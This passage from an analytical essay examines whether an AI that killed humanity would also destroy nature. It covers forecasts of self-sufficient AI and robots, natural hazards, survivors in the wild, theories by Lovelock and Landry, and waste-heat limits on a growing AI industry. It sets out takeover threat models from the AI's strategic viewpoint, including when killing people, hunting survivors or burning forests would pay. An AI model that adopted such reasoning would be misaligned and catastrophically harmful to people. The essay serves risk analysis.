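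Just to keep running, the AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their power stations, buildings and chips. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient and run more copies on the same machines. After that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and with rare events such as solar storms, which can damage power grids.

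Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be clever enough to run every power station while people still did all the repairs by hand. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra doesn't expect this gap to last more than a couple of years, because companies in the AI industry will hurry to automate their own work.

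### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. She debated this in 2026 with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they agree on what would count as self-sufficient AI but not on how long it will take. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He sees a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

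Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is not good enough. If so, better AI could suddenly make existing designs useful. Lee doubts that the hardware is good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, so a person can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing.

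Lee worries even more about durability and repair. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't replace a person who can work for 30 years. He has also seen simpler machines spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company he visited has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no great technical breakthrough. He thinks getting from a working humanoid prototype to the 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots needed would take another 10 to 20 years.

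They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up at work and never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on many of these tasks by then, because automating them is profitable. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. But an AI that had just killed everyone would have a limited supply of working parts to learn on.

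Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a chip factory also depends on mines, shipping and thousands of component makers, many of which have less to gain from automation. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work in these industries, much as a single language model learned to write both essays and code.

Cotra's forecast also allows that AIs might not need conventional robots. Very intelligent AIs might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Such machines matter for takeover by elimination because making them might not require a huge, visible industry. Lee accepts that something like this may be possible but thinks it could take decades.

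### Robots and chip factories in late 2026

Most of the world's robots do a narrow job in one place. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a press release from the International Federation of Robotics, puts the number of industrial robots in use in 2025 at a record 5 million, up 9% in a year. Lee expects machines like these to keep needing people to bring them parts and fix them. He therefore treats humanoids as the best early sign that he is wrong, because they could do the jobs that specialised robots leave to humans.

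Humanoid robot production is growing quickly. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports a higher count from the head of a Chinese industry body, who said that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of the year. Counterpoint's worldwide figure for those six months was about 22,000.

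The totals overstate how many of these robots do useful work. More than 60% of the first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and education, according to Yang's *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026). Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. The founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimates that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 are working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The same article reports that Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in the industry, took in just $174,362 in the first half of 2026. The robotics federation says humanoids still have to prove they are reliable and efficient, according to ProcessOnline's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*.

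Chipmaking still depends on skilled people too. The head of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, said in June that the company was most short of talent, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). Yu (2026), in *TSIA 30*, describes a dense network of specialised Taiwanese firms that competitors find hard to reproduce. Neither report measures how much of the work machines already do. A company can be short of engineers because it is expanding, but the chip industry would be unlikely to struggle to hire people if it could run without them.

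Rough arithmetic shows why these numbers do not settle the argument. Suppose manufacturers make 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If production doubled every year, they would have made a total of 100 million by about 2036, in time for Cotra's forecast. If it quadrupled every year, roughly the rate at which Counterpoint found shipments growing in the first half, they would reach that total by about 2032.

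But the robots would also have to last. A fleet of 100 million needs 10 million replacements a year if each robot works for ten years, and more than 5 billion if each works for a week. The production figures support Cotra's forecast, but the evidence on what the robots can do still favours Lee. The most useful new evidence would be how long humanoids work between repairs. Both Cotra and Lee say they would change their minds if robots improved much faster or slower than they expect.

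### An AI that still needs some people

Long before AI can do without humans, it might need only some of them. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that survives with the help of a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do. Lee thinks such a society could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he expects it would need tens of millions of workers in the right places. If the AI needed something from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be at that mine to do the work that robots couldn't. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to work out the number and track it as it falls.

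An AI's need for human workers is a reason to expect some people to survive, but a poor reason to expect most people to. Suppose it needed 10 million workers, and another 40 million people to feed them, treat them and raise their children. Those 50 million people would be about 0.6% of humanity, so the AI could let more than 99% of people die and still have its workforce.

A partial catastrophe on that scale would be hard to arrange, however. The AI would have to protect its chosen workers from whatever killed everyone else, then keep them working for it even though it had killed their friends. If it needed people with rare skills in hundreds of towns, it might do better to take power with as few deaths as possible. A smaller workforce would be easier to protect and guard. Cotra notes that if the AI needed only hundreds or thousands of workers, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors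 might be enough.

An AI's need for human workers might also delay extinction rather than prevent it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional takeover in which a war between people who accept AI rule and people who reject it kills a large part of humanity. The survivors live pleasantly for a time while the AIs quietly build a robot economy that doesn't need people. The AIs then begin harvesting all living things, including humans, for materials and fuel.

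In this story, nature does not outlive humanity. By the time the AIs kill the last people, they are secure and want the raw materials. An AI that waits until it no longer needs humans may also have become strong enough not to fear them. If it kills them anyway, its reasons are more likely to apply to forests too, as wanting raw materials does.

### Too weak to rule, strong enough to live alone

Takeover by elimination requires an AI that can survive without people but can't control them. An AI that meets the first condition is less likely to meet the second, because its own mines, factories and robots would give it much of what it needs to build an army. With a big enough army, it would not have to kill everyone to be safe.

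Cotra's later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, helps show where both conditions might hold. She distinguishes three stages in the automation of any industry. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can barely produce something without human help, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left.

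Once AI reaches supremacy in producing and running more AI, she expects that every country will rely on a fully automated military and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried. Takeover by elimination therefore belongs between adequacy, when AI could survive alone, and supremacy, when it would no longer need to kill anyone.

No one knows how long that period would last. Cotra expects AI to go from barely adequate at AI research to better than humans within a few years, and to produce systems that learn physical skills quickly. After that, automating the rest of the AI industry would mostly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. If she is right, the period in which an AI could survive without humans but not rule them might be short. If robots improve as slowly as Lee expects, the period would start much later but might also last longer.

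There would probably be a period when an AI could survive without people but could not yet rule them, because ruling them takes more machines. Suppose 10 million robots could keep a small AI economy going. Guarding 8.2 billion people with one robot for every hundred would take 82 million.

The robots might also belong to companies and governments that could switch them off. An AI that seized them in a surprise attack might control them only until their owners responded. In that case, it could keep using the robots only if everyone died. RAND has warned that a software update could one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control.

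This weakens the AI Impacts argument about detection. Building a robot economy in secret would be difficult, but an AI might not have to. If companies automate their mines, power stations and chip factories to make money, the AI can learn all the necessary skills openly, and people would have no particular reason to think that the automation was preparation for killing them. The argument that killing everyone would be suicide is strong for an AI that depends on human workers, but it gets weaker as people hand over more jobs.

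If several countries had automated their economies, an AI that killed all humans would still face the other countries' AIs, which would have their own robots and factories. Killing everyone would secure its power only if humans were the main obstacle, or if the AIs had agreed to act together. An AI far ahead of its rivals would not have this problem, but it would also have a better chance of becoming dominant if it waited.

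An AI might also kill everyone before it could survive alone, because it overestimated its abilities or did not need to survive to achieve its goals. Its computers would stop as the power failed and spare parts ran out. Humans would be extinct without a lasting AI takeover, so estimates that assume a successful takeover would omit this case. If the AI used a disease that affected only humans, most other life would survive, with no AI industry left to threaten it.

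## Judging whether the natural environment could threaten its power

An AI that killed everyone and kept generating its own electricity would still share the Earth with forests, oceans, volcanoes and weather. If these could cause it to lose its power over the world, it would have much the same reason to destroy them as it had to destroy people. The argument that only humans would go extinct depends on the assumption that nature would threaten the AI's position much less than humans do. That assumption is probably right, but nature could harm an AI in several ways that people often fail to distinguish.

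### Opponents, hazards and limits

An opponent watches the AI and plans against it. If the AI posts guards around its largest data centre, saboteurs can attack the power line instead. The AI then has to guard the line too, and keep improving its defences for as long as the saboteurs keep planning new attacks. This is part of why Soares expects an AI to find killing people easier than monitoring them.

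A natural hazard can damage the AI, but it doesn't adapt to the AI's defences. A wall that stops nine floods out of ten will keep stopping nine out of ten, so the AI can work out how often floods come, build the wall and turn to other things.

A natural limit restricts how much the AI can build, or how fast, but doesn't take away what it already has. Cotra mentions the Earth's carrying capacity for AI "life", which machines would eventually reach if they couldn't leave the planet. A limit threatens an AI's power only if a rival can avoid it. For example, an AI that can't build more than a thousand data centres still rules the world if nobody else has any.

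Forests and oceans can't oppose an AI the way humans can, because they don't plan. Evolution comes closest to opposition, since pests become resistant to poisons, but this happens only because the survivors breed, not because pests aim to disable the AI. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, a summary of work by the philosopher Forrest Landry, adds that nothing in the existing ecosystem would try to eat a machine made of silicon. Human survivors could still hide in the wild, though, and a new species capable of opposing the AI could eventually evolve.

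### Storms, eruptions and rust

In a geomagnetic storm, magnetised gas from the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through long power lines. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours, and the "Carrington" storm of September 1859 was stronger. *Extreme solar events* (Cliver and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates of the average wait for a storm of roughly the 1859 size, which range from 49 to 333 years, with a median of 93. *Solar extreme events* (2015) compares two estimates of the chance of such a storm in a decade, 12% and 3%, which fit the same range. *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms* (Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues, 2012) gives a wait of about 500 years, but this is based on the assumption that the 1859 storm was about twice as strong as in the other estimates.

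Small yearly chances add up. If *p* is the chance of a storm in any one year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

With an annual probability *p* of 1 in 93, the chance of at least one storm of this kind is 66% over a century and more than 99.99% over a thousand years. An AI planning for the next millennium would have to survive about eleven of them.

The AI's chances of withstanding natural disasters depend heavily on how many sites it has and whether it can rebuild them. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1% chance a year of being destroyed by a local disaster such as a flood, a fire or a nearby eruption.

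| Chance that the AI is still running | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 37% | 0.004% |
| Ten sites, no rebuilding | 99% | 0.04% |
| Ten sites, each rebuilt within a year | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| The same, plus a worldwide disaster every 10,000 years on average | 99% | 90% |

An AI with ten sites that it can't rebuild will eventually lose them all. If it can rebuild them, local disasters pose almost no threat, because they would have to destroy all ten sites in the same year. The remaining risk comes from disasters that hit every site at once, and adding sites on the same planet does little to reduce it.

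Geomagnetic storms are partly of this kind, since Cliver and colleagues find that the largest ones disturb the magnetic field over much of the world. But they are far more dangerous to power grids than to chips in a building. The 1859 storm took most of a day to arrive from the Sun, and an AI with that much warning could disconnect its long power lines and run each site on its own panels and batteries. The worst time for a storm would be soon after the AI had killed the people who repair the grid, when it had few robots and no spare transformers.

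Large eruptions are rarer. Lara Mani and Mike Cassidy estimate that magnitude-seven eruptions happen once every 625 years, and put the chance of one this century at about one in six, according to the University of Cambridge. The last, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about a degree. The cooling ruined harvests, which led to famine, uprisings and epidemics. An AI would not depend on harvests, but its solar panels would produce less power for a year or two and it would have to clear ash. This would be serious only if it had no other source of electricity.

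Natural disasters big enough to wipe out a species spread over the whole planet seem to be very rare. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude that the yearly chance of humans going extinct from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They base this on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million at the first rate and about 10% at the second.

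Humanity's long survival is only modest reassurance for an AI, because people survived all that time without depending on electricity. When an extreme geomagnetic storm struck in September 1770, someone in Japan drew the aurora, but the same storm today could damage transformers on several continents. The human record shows only that the species is tough, and a new AI economy might be about as fragile as an industrial civilisation.

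Rust and wear are more predictable. The AI has to repair the damage they cause every year, and an AI that can't do this isn't self-sufficient and will fail whatever it does to the forests.

Hardly any of these hazards would give an AI a reason to destroy living things, because doing so would not stop a solar storm or an eruption. Some hazards do come from living things. Overgrown trees touching power lines in Ohio helped start the August 2003 blackout, which hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The remedy was to cut back the trees along the lines, and an AI could do the same without touching the rest of the forest. Natural hazards could end a new AI's hold on power if it depended on a few vulnerable sites, but they would mostly just slow the growth of an established one.

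### Survivors in the wild

Wilderness might matter more as a hiding place for people than as a direct threat to an AI. Forests, mountains and remote coasts offer food, water and cover. If an AI killed people because they might build a rival, a few thousand survivors in the Amazon would still pose that risk, and the AI might burn the forest to kill them.

Between 1962 and 1971, American forces sprayed about 20 million gallons of herbicide over South Vietnam, partly to strip away the forest that hid their enemy, but they still lost the war. They sprayed only where they thought the enemy was, and an AI short of machines would also have to target only the places where it suspected a threat.

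The survivors would take a very long time to rival the AI technologically. If a chip industry needs at least 100 million people, a group of 5,000 growing by 1% a year would take about 1,000 years to reach that number, or about 500 years at 2%. They would also have to relearn most of what their ancestors knew. Over those centuries, the AI could build an industry that no human society could challenge.

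But people don't need chips to wreck a data centre. A few hundred survivors with rifles, explosives and a map of the grid could do real damage in the first months, when the AI had only enough robots to keep some of its computers running. Many of them would be in abandoned towns rather than the wilderness, because towns would have tinned food, fuel and tools, and anyone planning to cut a power line would do better to stay near it.

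**An AI would therefore have the strongest reason to clear forests early on, when it could least spare the robots.** Any robot it sent to burn trees would have to be taken off repairs. Later it would have machines to spare, but the survivors would no longer be a serious danger, and it could watch the forests instead of clearing them. The world has about 40 million square kilometres of forest. One drone for every 100 square kilometres would take 400,000 drones, less than 1% of the 82 million robots it would have needed to guard all of humanity.

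An AI could never be sure that it had found everyone, but its doubts would fade. Suppose it initially puts the chance that a hidden group exists at 50%, and its patrols would have a 10% chance each year of finding such a group. After 50 years of finding nobody, the probability that the group exists would fall to about 0.5%. Survivors in the wild would therefore threaten the AI's power mainly for a short period. If they all died, the AI would no longer have this reason to destroy their habitat.

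### A new technological species

With humans gone, another species might eventually evolve to build machines. Crows and chimpanzees already use tools, and an AI might plan for a future longer than animals have existed.

In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), the scientist James Lovelock stresses how slowly intelligence evolves, and puts the time from the Sun's formation to the emergence of humans at about 4 billion years. That overstates how long intelligence would take to evolve again, because evolution wouldn't have to restart from single cells. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split roughly 6 or 7 million years ago. If no apes or monkeys survived, a better guide might be the 66 million years since the extinction of the dinosaurs, when the ancestors of today's primates were small mammals.

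None of these figures gives a reliable waiting time, since only one species is known to have developed advanced technology. Perhaps no other species ever would. Dinosaurs lived for more than 160 million years without leaving any sign of it, and chimpanzees have not developed it either, though they have had as long as humans since the two lineages split.

Even if evolution were very fast, the AI would have plenty of warning. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, so an AI that inspected the Earth once every thousand years would have had about 3,300 chances to intervene between those tools and the first computer. If it found a species that looked dangerous, it could deal with that species and leave the others alone. It would have no good reason to sterilise the planet now to prevent a danger that would take millions of years to develop and would be easy to see coming.

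### Lovelock's case for keeping the planet alive

James Lovelock argued that machines would need living things. His Gaia hypothesis holds that life and the Earth together regulate conditions on the planet and keep it habitable. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that AI would give rise to wholly electronic beings that design and build themselves, which he called cyborgs. He thought they would not go to war with humans, because both would need the organic world to keep the Earth cool.

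The argument begins with the Sun, which has grown brighter since life began. Living things have offset this by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, and much of that carbon now lies in chalk and limestone made from the shells of sea creatures. Plants also cool their surroundings directly. Lovelock's example, reported in the NZ Herald, is a conifer that stays cooler than a nearby slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water.

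Without this cooling, the oceans might warm until they released enough water vapour, a greenhouse gas, to make the heating self-sustaining. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock sets the limit at an average surface temperature of 47°C. Chips can run hotter than that, but he argues that an ocean planet past this limit would head towards a state like that of Venus, where no machine could last either.

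Lovelock himself considers it very unlikely that the whole surface will get anywhere near 47°C in the imaginable future. The average today is about 15°C, though he thinks 30°C might be a tipping point. Rough arithmetic suggests that even the death of all plants would not cause that much warming quickly. Land plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon. If the AI burned all of it, carbon dioxide would rise from a little over 400 parts per million to a little over 600, which would warm the world by about 2°C. The death of ocean life and the loss of carbon from soils would add to this. Over hundreds of thousands of years, volcanoes could add much more carbon dioxide, and rocks would absorb it more slowly without life.

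So the AI would have a long time to find a substitute. The eruption of 1815 shows that particles high in the air can cool the Earth by a degree, and an AI that could run a chip industry could probably put particles there deliberately. It could also crush rock to absorb carbon dioxide, or move its computers to colder places. Chip factories also need a lot of very pure water, but most rain begins as evaporation from the sea, which would continue on a lifeless Earth. Forests help keep some inland regions wet, so an AI that cut them down might have to pipe in water or move its factories.

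Dependence on a living climate therefore limits a misaligned AI's growth but doesn't threaten its power. It also gives the AI a reason to leave nature alone while substitutes take a lot of resources to build. Lovelock allows for this when he writes that the machines will need the organic world "initially at least". Euronews (2019) quotes his view that the age of cyborgs "will probably be the final era of life on Earth".

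The argument also gives an AI much less reason to spare humans than Lovelock supposed. Plankton and conifers would keep cooling the planet if every person died, and they would do it better without people burning fuel and clearing land. If he is right about the cooling, an AI has a reason to spare forests that does not apply to people, which makes human-only extinction more likely.

### The claim that machines need a dead planet

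Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who writes about his work, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They think machines able to maintain themselves would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for life, even if no AI decided to. They call this process substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material a mind or body is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, argues that no fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem could be compatible with biological life.

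As Ellen explains in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, an AI's hardware wears out, so the AI must keep producing new parts. Some parts will happen to change their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts like them, for example by making a factory slightly better suited to producing them, and so they become more common. Over time, this selection pushes the environment towards the conditions machines need, which would kill living things. Making chips requires furnaces hotter than 1,400°C, while computers run best in the cold. Machines also last longer without oxygen, which rusts them. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this process would drive the whole ecosystem extinct in less than 500 years.

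However, a furnace can run at 1,400°C without the whole planet being that hot. People have run steelworks and freezers within a few miles of farms for generations, though they have polluted a good deal of land in the process. Ellen agrees that an AI could measure and control temperature and pressure, but worries that its controls would miss countless subtler effects.

Keeping oxygen out of computer halls by filling them with nitrogen would also be far easier than removing it from the air. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Using it all up by rusting iron would take about 2.8 million billion tonnes of iron, or roughly one and a half million years of steel production at today's rate. Killing the plants would not get rid of the oxygen soon either, because what they had already made would last for a very long time.

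The dispute depends on whether preserving an AI's goals against evolutionary pressure takes more control than any system could have. *What if Alignment is not enough* takes this as a premise without presenting the proof, and readers disagreed about it in the comments. One pointed out that engineers run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups, and that a more intelligent system should be better at this. A defender of the theory replied with the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. That example shows that mistakes get through, but regulators then grounded similar planes and had them inspected, so it doesn't show that mistakes accumulate until nobody can correct them.

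Selection also needs variation, and an AI could copy its own software with very little variation. If it kept three copies and corrected each bit by majority vote, an error would survive only if two copies went wrong in the same place. If each copy of a bit had a one-in-a-billion chance of error between checks, the chance of two errors in the same place would be about 3 × (10⁻⁹)², or three in a billion billion. Ellen replies that methods for correcting bits don't extend to a whole industry, in which factories, mines and machines affect each other in ways nobody listed beforehand. This is a fair point about factories, but it doesn't establish that their side effects would all push in one direction, or that they would overpower an AI trying to protect a forest.

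The theory is more plausible for many AIs competing to expand than for one AI that controls what gets built. Competitors that used resources to keep rivers clean might lose ground to those that didn't. A single AI in control could accept slower growth because it would have no rivals to overtake it.

Landry would answer that the ruling AI has no reason to preserve life, because life could survive only behind a barrier that the machines maintained perfectly for ever, and living things could offer them nothing in return. He considers exchanges of physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, but living things could also provide the cooling that Lovelock describes, at least for a time. An AI that valued the life behind the barrier would not need anything in return, and one commenter complained that Landry's argument merely restates the problem of making an AI care.

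If Landry and Ellen are right, living things would lose out because they stand in the way of conditions that suit machines better, even if they never threatened the AI. Their argument is a reason to worry about what a machine economy would do over centuries, but it adds very little to the case for destroying the biosphere as a precaution.

### When clearing nature would pay

Suppose that secure power is worth 1 to the AI. Let *r* be the chance that living nature will cost it that power, and *s* the share of this risk that clearing nature would remove. Clearing has a price too. Let *c* be the chance of losing power that it adds, for example by taking robots away from repairs, and *v* the value the AI places on nature. Clearing pays only if

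*s* × *r* > *c* + *v*.

Suppose a new AI faces survivors in the forests, and that *r* is 1% (the numbers here are invented). If burning the forests would remove only a third of that risk, because people could also hide elsewhere, it would lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points. If the work raised the chance of a fatal breakdown by one percentage point, the AI would do better to leave the forests standing, even if it cared nothing for them. It might still burn one valley where it knew people were hiding.

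An established AI could clear everything with almost no danger to itself, so *c* might be close to zero. But *r* would also be tiny, so an AI that valued nature even very slightly would leave it alone, just as a dominant AI that valued humans very slightly would spare them. An AI that placed no value on nature and had no better use for its machines might still clear everything to remove the last trace of risk, though it would probably have wanted the land and materials anyway.

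The risk would be greater for an AI no longer made of silicon and metal. Bacteria might eat the tiny, partly biological machines that Cotra imagines, or compete with them, so the AI would have a reason to kill microbes wherever it kept them. It might grow them in sterile, sealed tanks, as drug companies do with cells. If it wanted its machines to spread through soil and sea, it might prefer to sterilise both.

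Destroying nature would also be irreversible. Living things contain millions of working chemical designs, many of which nobody has studied, and an AI that destroyed them could not get them back if it later found a use for them. An AI that was unsure whether it needed the biosphere could keep it and decide later, as long as leaving it alone meant giving up few resources.

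## Calculating what its industry would do to the living world

An AI with no reason to fear forests or oceans could still destroy them by building. After killing everyone, it would go on collecting sunlight and digging up raw materials, and plants and animals need the same sunlight and ground. Nature would therefore have less chance to recover than after a nuclear war, when the explosions would stop and forests would eventually spread over the ruined cities. Humans have driven many species extinct by taking over the land they lived on, and an AI with better technology could do the same to almost all species. On this argument, an AI that wiped out humanity would probably wipe out nature as well.

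The most extreme version of the argument ends with the AI taking the planet apart. About 12 million tonnes of rock and metal lie under each square metre of the Earth's surface, where they are of very little use for most goals. An AI that wanted as much energy and computing as possible could mine all this material, launch it into space and use it to build solar collectors around the Sun.

An AI that values nature for its own sake, but not people, would be an exception to this argument. An AI that killed everyone only because they might switch it off would be a weaker exception, since it would still build industry afterwards.

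A more capable form of life doesn't always wipe out its competitors. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to most life at the time. Organisms that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts. But that change took many millions of years, so other life had time to adapt or retreat. The effect of an AI's industry on nature would depend largely on how fast that industry grew.

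### Which damage would come first

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the biosphere would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Christiano replies that the by-products of rapid industrialisation, which could wreck the Earth's climate, are much more important and more plausible.

Rough arithmetic supports Christiano. Civilisation uses about 20 terawatts, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much. An industry that started at today's size would have to double about 44 times to use the Sun's entire output. Taking the Earth apart would require that output for about a week, or all the sunlight the Earth absorbs for more than 60 million years, so that would also have to wait until industry had grown far larger. But industry could make the planet too hot for most large animals after only about ten doublings.

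Soares also suggests that an AI could burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalls, without having rechecked, that a square metre of it holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight. That is about right for land, where plants hold roughly a week's worth. Burning all land plants would release about as much energy as civilisation uses in 25 years. That could give an AI a reason to burn them early on, when it was short of power, but it would add very little for one that already had solar panels covering a continent.

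### The Earth's energy balance

Almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. A data centre turns its electricity into warm air, and even the light from a lamp warms whatever absorbs it. A planet can lose this heat only by radiating it to space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple model of this process. When the temperature is steady,

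absorbed sunlight + waste heat = heat radiated to space.

In symbols,

*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + *Q* = *τσT*⁴.

Here *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *A* is the share of it that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Dividing by four averages the sunlight over the whole globe, which has four times the area of the disc facing the Sun. *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, and *T* is the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). *σ* is a physical constant, and *τ* accounts for the heat that greenhouse gases trap.

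The Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre, and its average temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. If the atmosphere stays the same, the waste heat needed to reach a temperature *T* is therefore

*Q* = 238 × [(*T*/288)⁴ − 1].

For 10 degrees of warming, *T* is 298. The fourth power of 298/288 is about 1.146, so *Q* is 238 × 0.146, or about 35 watts per square metre.

Today's waste heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which by this formula warms the world by only about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre. Anyone looking only at present figures could reasonably ignore waste heat. But 35 is only about 870 times 0.04, and steady growth can multiply energy use by 870 surprisingly soon. If energy use grows by a fraction *g* each year, the time needed is

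ln(870) ÷ ln(1 + *g*).

That is about 680 years at 1% growth, 48 years at 15%, and just under 10 years if energy use doubles every year. The table gives the same calculation for other temperatures.

| Warming | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Multiple of today | Years at 1% growth | Years at 15% | Years if doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 20 | 510 | 627 | 45 | 9.0 |
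| 10 degrees | 35 | 870 | 680 | 48 | 9.8 |
| 42 degrees | 172 | 4,300 | 841 | 60 | 12.1 |
| 85 degrees (boiling point) | 432 | 10,800 | 933 | 66 | 13.4 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of 6 degrees might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide, because species that depend on each other would die out together. At 10 to 12 degrees, heat stress would affect many species and make large areas uninhabitable for most mammals. At about 42 degrees, the planet could start losing its water to space.

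Ten degrees of warming would not end all life. Life recovered from a couple of past mass extinctions that involved temperature changes of about that size. But those changes ended, whereas an AI's industry might keep growing. If it doubled every year, it would go from the first threshold in the table to the loss of the oceans' water in only about three years.

The AI might stop before then because computers and power stations work less efficiently in hot surroundings. But machines could withstand another 20 or 30 degrees much more easily than a rainforest could.

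### Checking the formula

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) find that energy use growing by 15% a year would heat the Earth to boiling point in 67 years. The table gives 66 years, but the close match is partly a coincidence. They treat growth as continuous, which makes it slightly faster than adding 15% once a year. At a continuous 15%, 10 degrees of warming would take 45 years instead of 48. Their result also implies a starting temperature of about 255 kelvin, roughly what the Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from 288 kelvin, their method gives 62 years.

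A bigger problem is that the 67-year estimate applies 15% annual growth to all of civilisation's energy use from the first day. That is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which was only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If AI's use alone grew that fast, boiling point would be about 100 years away.

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, calculates that if a superintelligence raised economic growth to 35% a year, the oceans would boil about 26 years after its invention. He assumes that energy use would grow 0.9 times as fast as the economy, or by 31.5% a year, but he gets 26 years by dividing by 35%. Dividing by 31.5% gives about 30 years, a figure he also mentions.

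These calculations all give the temperature at which the planet would eventually settle, but the oceans take time to warm. At 35 watts per square metre, heating their top 100 metres by 10 degrees would take at least two and a half years. That delay hardly matters if growth takes centuries, but it could add a year or two if industry doubled every year. Boiling the deep oceans would take much longer.

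The formula also leaves out the ways warming causes more warming, such as by adding water vapour to the air. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect it to warm the world by about 3 degrees. At that rate, 10 degrees of warming would take only about 13 watts per square metre.

*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) compares the simple formula with detailed climate models. Some of these models predict a runaway greenhouse effect if sunlight became 10% stronger, while others put the threshold above 21%. Such an effect would certainly make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. These thresholds correspond to roughly 24 to 50 watts of waste heat per square metre, so the 35 watts that would warm the Earth by 10 degrees in the simple formula might be enough to destroy nearly all life.

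These corrections change the dates less than they change the temperatures. The dates depend most on how long each doubling takes. If 13 watts were enough instead of 35, an industry doubling every year would reach the limit only about 17 months sooner. Making every machine produce a tenth as much heat for the same output would delay the limit by a little over three years.

### How fast an automated economy could double

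The world economy now takes decades to double, largely because factories need workers, who can't be manufactured. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI replaced all of them. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and what machines and buildings each one holds, to calculate how fast the whole system could copy itself. An automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its output about once a year. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years.

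His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the costs of robots and computer chips, harder mining, more expensive energy and construction delays, and estimates a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. The economy would grow at roughly half that rate if people consumed some of the output, but an AI that had killed everyone could put all of it into growth. The third part of the series allows for the AI changing how it makes things, such as by putting up cheaper buildings that don't last as long, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

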